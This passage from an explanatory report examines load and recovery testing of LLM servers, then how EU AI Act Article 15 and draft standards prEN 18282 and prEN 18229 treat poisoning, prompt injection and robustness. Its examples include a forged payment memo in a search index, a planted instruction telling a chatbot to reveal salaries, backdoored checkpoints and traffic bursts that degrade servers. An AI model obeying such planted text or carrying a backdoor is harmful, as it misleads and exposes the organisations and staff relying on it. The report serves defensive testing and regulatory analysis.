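A shorter test with heavier traffic might have missed the leaks. One server leaked 31 KB an hour when overloaded and 103 KB an hour under light load, which suggests that the leak depended more on elapsed time than on the number of requests. Cotroneo and Cukic leave open whether particular requests can speed up a leak, but a soak test with hostile traffic could answer that.

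### Recovery time

A load test also needs to continue after the load falls. ISTQB defines spike testing as checking whether a system responds correctly to a sudden burst and then returns to a steady state. In *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, Huang and Liu (2026) found that an AI server may not return to a steady state after a burst.

Huang and Liu ran vLLM with simulated agents, which send the whole conversation back to the model at every step. Because the server has a cache, it normally has to process only the new text. Huang and Liu compared 12 pairs of 90-minute runs. Both runs in a pair had identical ordinary traffic, but one also had a five-minute burst that raised arrivals to 2.5 times the normal rate. In nine pairs, only the run with the burst stayed degraded for the remaining 70 minutes. Both runs stayed degraded in two pairs, and neither did in the remaining pair.

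The burst left more open conversations competing for the cache, so the server discarded calculations that it soon needed again. Repeating them slowed every conversation, which kept more conversations open as new ones arrived and further increased competition for the cache. In the degraded runs, the share of input the server could reuse fell from about 95% to 10–12%.

Huang and Liu date a server's recovery to the first five-minute window after which the reused share stays at 80% or more. They require at least ten minutes of further observation, so that a brief improvement doesn't count. They then tried several remedies on servers that had already collapsed.

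| Remedy | Runs that recovered | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 8 | – |
| Limit new conversations | 2 of 8 | 21–23 minutes |
| Adjust the limit by response time and pause some conversations | 5 of 7 | 14–25 minutes |
| Cap active conversations and pause the excess | 7 of 7 | 6 minutes or less |
| Cap the cache memory that active conversations need and pause the excess | 7 of 7 | Under 5 minutes |

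Limiting new conversations often failed because open ones kept competing for the cache. Pausing some of the open conversations let the others finish, but full recovery took longer. With the memory cap, conversations that started in the 20 minutes after the remedy took a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 3.8 minutes on servers that had never collapsed.

The size of the burst matters too. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, tested ten-minute surges on another serving program, SGLang. The server recovered within 20 minutes from a surge that raised arrivals by 33%. In the hour after a surge that doubled arrivals, it completed 17 conversations at an acceptable speed, compared with 138 without a surge. A burst can therefore leave a server unable to keep up with ordinary traffic that it could handle before. These surges were not hostile, but an attacker who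 could create one might slow a server long after a short attack ended.

Recovery time also depends on whether it is measured until the server is back or until waits return to normal. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) tested recovery by shutting down one of two servers under a load that one server could not sustain alone. An ordinary restart took 148 seconds, while a standby copy took over in 5.8 seconds. During the restart, the median wait for an answer to start rose from 1.3 to about 20 seconds. Waits remained long even after the second server returned, because the queue still had to clear.

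None of these recovery tests measured whether the answers were correct. Huang and Liu's main simulated conversations were random tokens, so they had no right answers to check. A tester could send the same scored questions, both ordinary and adversarial, before, during and after a burst, and record when speed and accuracy each return to normal. Accuracy might recover later than speed, for example if the service keeps shortening its answers until the queue has cleared.

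## Poisoning resistance tests in European law and standards

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, will soon require companies to protect their high-risk AI systems against data poisoning. These systems include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. A tool that recommends employees for promotion could be high-risk, but a chatbot that answers questions about expenses normally would not be.

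### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

The provider must state the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. For robustness, the system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or its surroundings. The Act suggests backups and fail-safe plans for this. A system that keeps learning after release also needs protection against feedback loops, in which its biased outputs influence what it learns next.

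For cybersecurity, Article 15 of the Act requires the system to withstand attempts by unauthorised people to change its use, outputs or performance. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. In the Act, data poisoning means manipulating the training data set, and model poisoning means manipulating pre-trained components used in training. A company that fine-tunes a backdoored checkpoint would therefore probably have a model poisoning problem.

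The article sets no maximum attack success rate (ASR), minimum accuracy or number of test runs.

These duties were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the promotion tool, from 2 August 2026. An amendment moved that date to 2 December 2027. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

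### How a standard turns a duty into evidence

It is hard to prove that a level of cybersecurity is "appropriate", so a harmonised standard gives providers more definite criteria to meet. The European Commission requests the standard, and the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write it. The Commission then assesses the result and lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Once it is listed, authorities presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers don't have to use the standard, but if they don't, they must show in another way that they meet those requirements.

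*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that a document containing only recommendations can't give a presumption of conformity with the Act. A standard needs requirements that someone can check.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to complete the process. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft failed its public enquiry in January. The countries that voted for it were too few and represented too little of the population, and the enquiry produced 1,288 comments. CEN and CENELEC (2026) announced the standard's publication in July, and the Commission announced its listing in the Official Journal on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.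 EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, so following it doesn't establish that a particular system resists poisoning.

### Data poisoning in prEN 18282

The standard that would cover poisoning, prEN 18282, is still a draft. The May text, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines a data poisoning attack as one that manipulates training data to affect a system's behaviour. The definition also includes poisoning data used during inference (when the model produces its answers) or retrieval. The drafters adapted the definition from a draft international standard.

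This definition is broader than the Act's. It covers the forged memo in the company's search index, which the NIST taxonomy classifies as indirect prompt injection. But the draft's scope clause repeats the Act's narrower wording about the training dataset. A provider who read only that clause might test the training data but not the index.

The draft separately defines indirect prompt injection as an attack that hides instructions in material the system later reads. A memo with a false account number contains no instruction, but one that tells the chatbot to reveal salaries does, and it could fit both definitions. A test report should therefore describe what the testers planted as well as name the category.

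The draft covers the Act's five kinds of measures in the same order. It is written for high-risk systems, but providers of other systems can use it too, so the forged memo can serve as an example.

| Measure | What the company might do about a forged memo |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Restrict who can add payment notices to the shared drive |
| Detect | Flag any new document that changes a supplier's account number |
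| Respond | Remove the memo from the search index and warn staff |
| Resolve | Find out how the memo got in and close that route |
| Control | Require a person to confirm every new account before a payment |

In the draft, detection includes attempted attacks and can happen during training, deployment or operation. Control means limiting an attack's consequences over time so that the system can keep running at an acceptable level of risk. A company could measure detection by the share of planted memos it catches and the share of genuine notices it wrongly flags. It could measure control by how much money would still go to the wrong account when detection fails.

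### The testing clauses

Clause 11 covers testing, with separate headings for poisoning resistance, adversarial inputs, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and composite and red-team testing. The section on adversarial testing has subsections on choosing the relevant attacks, designing and running the test, and stating what the attacker is assumed to know.

Another heading, "Life cycle triggers", suggests that certain events in a system's life cycle should trigger testing. Retraining should be one of them, because further training can make a backdoor much more active, as it did in the command-line agents.

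The acceptance criteria have their own clause, 11.9. According to the page numbers in the contents list, that clause and the one on poisoning resistance are each less than a page long, which leaves little room for separate limits for many kinds of system. According to the scope clause, the document provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. These could be numerical limits or rules for choosing and justifying a limit.

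The free sample of the draft gives only the headings of the testing clauses. The German standards organisation DIN sells the full text for at least €149.80, according to its *Artificial intelligence* (2026). On 27 November, EU Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency in how AI standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

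### After the public enquiry

The public enquiry on prEN 18282 ended on 14 July in Lithuania and on 15 July in Germany. The CEN and CENELEC project page in Lithuania lists the next stages as closing the enquiry and submitting the draft to a formal vote. A non-exhaustive search found no published result.

The CEN and CENELEC catalogue lists a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027, but that forecast was made before the enquiry ended. The two organisations had announced special measures to have key AI Act standards ready by the end of 2026, including a small group to finish the six most delayed drafts (CEN and CENELEC, 2025).

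EN 18286 reached the Official Journal about three months after publication. If prEN 18282 is published as forecast and takes equally long, providers of stand-alone systems will have between seven and eight months to use it before their duties begin. EN 18286 drew 1,288 comments, and a similar number on prEN 18282 could delay it and shorten that period considerably. Until the standard is in the Official Journal, passing its poisoning test gives a provider no presumption of conformity.

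### A separate standard for robustness

Robustness belongs to another draft series, prEN 18229, which is further behind. In February, ETUC reported that a draft on accuracy and robustness, then Part 2 of the series, was about to go to the Commission for review before its public enquiry. By July, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, Part 2 was about transparency, and none of the three parts listed covered accuracy or robustness. New projects began on 4 August for Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*).

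The renumbering can mislead readers. DIN's project page for Part 2 still has "Accuracy and robustness" in the title, but DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) describes a document about transparency. The document probably doesn't contain the robustness tests that the title suggests.

The cybersecurity draft is forecast to take about eight months from the start of its enquiry to publication. At that pace, Part 5 would have to enter enquiry by early April 2027 to be published before the December deadline.

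In the meantime, providers can use non-binding guidance. *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), from Spain's AI agency, AESIA, describes a test for a system that classifies complaints as true or false. The tester selects equal numbers of true and false complaints, randomly changes 5% of the words in each, and checks whether the classifications change. The most serious error is to classify a true complaint as false, because nobody may then deal with it properly.

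This tests ordinary variation in wording reasonably well, but a system could pass it and still fail when an attacker chooses a word carefully. Before counting failures, testers should check that the random changes haven't altered a complaint's meaning. AESIA also warns that a result for one set of examples doesn't necessarily hold for others.

DIN's *Information technology* lists a further project, ISO/IEC TS 25864, on assessing the resilience of AI systems. It gives a start date of 17 February 2026 but does not describe the project's scope. Resilience could include recovery from faults or bursts of traffic, but it is not yet clear whether the project will cover either. The project is also international, and an international standard gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act unless it goes through the European process.

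### Who tests for load?

The division between cybersecurity and robustness makes it unclear where load testing belongs. prEN 18282 defines a cybersecurity incident as one that compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, so hostile traffic that makes a system unusable would count. But it leaves the conventional security of servers and networks to other standards, and none of its testing headings mentions load or availability.

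In the JRC brief, robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system's surroundings. A sudden rush of ordinary users might fit this definition, though the brief doesn't mention traffic. The table gives a probable division based on these two documents.

| What goes wrong | Where the test probably belongs |
|---|---|
| Someone plants documents or crafts misleading questions | prEN 18282 |
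| A tool fails or returns damaged data, with no attacker | prEN 18229, Part 5 |
| Someone floods the server with ordinary requests | Conventional security standards |
| Someone sends short questions that cause very long answers | Unclear |
| Many employees use the system at the same time | Unclear, possibly prEN 18229, Part 5 |

The fourth case is especially hard to classify. The attack is specific to AI because it exploits the model's behaviour, but it damages the shared servers. A security team might leave it to the model's developers, who might treat it as a server capacity problem. It could fall under the draft's heading on exploiting the model or algorithm.

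Two teams working from separate standards could also each run their test correctly and still miss errors that appear only when adversarial inputs reach a busy server. The JRC brief recommends close coordination between the standards on cybersecurity and robustness, and a combined test might fit under the composite testing in prEN 18282.

Article 15 applies to the whole system, regardless of how CEN and CENELEC divide the standards. A sensible provider would therefore put one team in charge of testing the system against poisoned data, adversarial inputs and traffic load together. Customers who run the system on their own servers would need to repeat the load test, because the provider's results apply only to the provider's hardware and settings.

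### Should the limits be fixed?

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) criticise Article 15 for setting general aims for robustness without metrics or acceptable limits, and argue that the planned standards are too general to fill the gap. Providers must then interpret the requirements themselves, and could make arbitrary choices that achieve only superficial compliance.

They nevertheless oppose a single test for every system. They think a useful assessment has to specify which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand. Both depend on the data, the type of model and how people will use the system.

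They illustrate this with two systems that detect disease in medical images. In a study of kidney cancer, researchers tested a classifier against six adversarial attacks, each at three strengths. In a study of tuberculosis, they trained a classifier on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both studies measured how well the classifier distinguished positive from negative cases before and after the attacks or the switch to American X-rays, but only the first also reported an attack success rate (ASR). A limit on the ASR would not test whether the tuberculosis system works in another country.

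Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards that set shared principles and terms, and more detailed standards for each field. A regularly updated collection of recommended methods would let providers suggest new tests without waiting for a revised standard.

The draft standard prEN 18282 also argues for taking context into account, since the effectiveness of a security measure depends on the data, the model, the system's scale and its surroundings. Techniques differ in maturity, so when one isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use an alternative if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. The draft also states that no set of measures can guarantee protection against every attack. The JRC brief similarly argues that standards can't prescribe metrics and limits for every system but should set clear criteria for choosing them.

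Both sides therefore accept that limits should vary, but they disagree about how much a general standard can specify. The JRC wants general requirements that are clear enough to apply to particular systems, with standards for individual sectors only where necessary. Tamponi and colleagues consider it hardly feasible for robustness requirements to be both general and that clear. Their paper predates the May draft and concentrates on robustness, so it does not assess the poisoning tests in prEN 18282.

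Fixed limits are easier to audit, and a small company knows what it has to achieve. But a fixed limit on the attack success rate (ASR) means little unless the standard also fixes the attack, because a limit that looks strict can be easy to meet when the test uses a weak attack.

How successful attacks are counted matters just as much. A system that barely meets a 5% limit on attack success when the attacker has one try per question would have an attack success rate of about 99% if the attacker had 100 independent tries per question and any success counted.

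A standard could remove much of this ambiguity by requiring providers to report the number of tries, the attacker's knowledge, the error rates of any judge and the number of test runs. For poisoned training data, the provider should state the number of planted documents as well as their share, since the number mattered more in the 250-document study. The standard would not need to set one limit for everyone, and the acceptable rate could be much lower for an insulin pump than for a tool that sorts job applications.
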